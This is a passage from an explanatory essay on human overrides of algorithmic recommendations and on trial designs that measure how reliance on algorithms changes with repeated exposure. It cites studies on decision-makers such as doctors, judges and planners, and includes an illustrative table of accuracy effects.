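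Self-affirmation addresses the person's motive instead of the record. Before they face an unwelcome result, people write about something they value, such as family or faith, in the hope that they will feel less need to defend themselves. Whether this could help with overrides depends on why people explain failures badly. If planners blame luck because they overestimate how often they are right, as the players in the mole game seemed to do, feeling more secure would not correct the estimate. A trial would have to compare explanations from planners who did the exercise with those from planners who wrote about something neutral, after the same overrides and results.

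### Studying people as they get used to an algorithm

Any trial of these remedies also has to allow for how people change as they use an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, which the table illustrates with invented figures for how often doctors decide correctly in the sixth month of a trial. In this example, doctors who have never had the algorithm are right 70% of the time.

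| Effect | Comparison in month six | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Doctors using the algorithm for the first time (76%) against doctors who never had it (70%) | +6 points |
| Habituation | Doctors who have used it every month (73%) against first-time users (76%) | −3 points |
| Global | Doctors who have used it every month (73%) against doctors who never had it (70%) | +3 points |
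| Skilling | Doctors who have just lost it after five months (68%) against doctors who never had it (70%) | −2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A trial that reported only the global effect would show a modest benefit, but not that half of the original gain had disappeared. The gain might have shrunk because the doctors began to follow the algorithm uncritically, or because they saw it make mistakes and began to ignore it.

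Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning people to have the algorithm throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop at different times. A trial with twelve periods would need at least 24 people just to put one in each group, and many more for a reliable estimate. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that participants do not influence one another. Planners who discuss the software in the same meeting would break the second assumption, so a company might have to assign whole offices instead of individuals.

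Many trials randomize, case by case, whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain how this can mislead, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing for half of them, but follow it if it were always shown.

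In Raji and Liu's model, judges may also follow a tool less if it labels so many people high-risk that they cannot act on every warning, or if they see it make more mistakes. These are assumptions about behaviour, not findings, but they matter when interpreting override rates. If a court lowered the threshold for a high-risk label, overrides might rise even if no judge had changed their mind about the tool's accuracy.

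Case-by-case trials have an advantage in precision because each person serves as their own comparison. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, people followed the algorithm more the longer they used it. When this tendency was weak, Wang and Baiocchi's own design needed more than about 3,700 participants to give smaller overall errors than a case-by-case trial. It needed only about 175 when the tendency was four times as strong.

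Taking the algorithm away can also show what people have learned from it. In the experiments in Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, participants repeatedly decided when and how much to charge a vehicle on a journey. Precise numerical advice helped them most while they had it, but broad advice could leave them better prepared for a different environment once the advice stopped.

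Designs like these measure how decisions change, but Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out why. Researchers studying overrides could ask participants to explain each result as soon as they learn it, and then check whether those who credit the algorithm override it less in later periods. Having to give a reason changed what people did in Goodwin's experiment, so the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of each group for explanations and compare their later decisions with the other half's.
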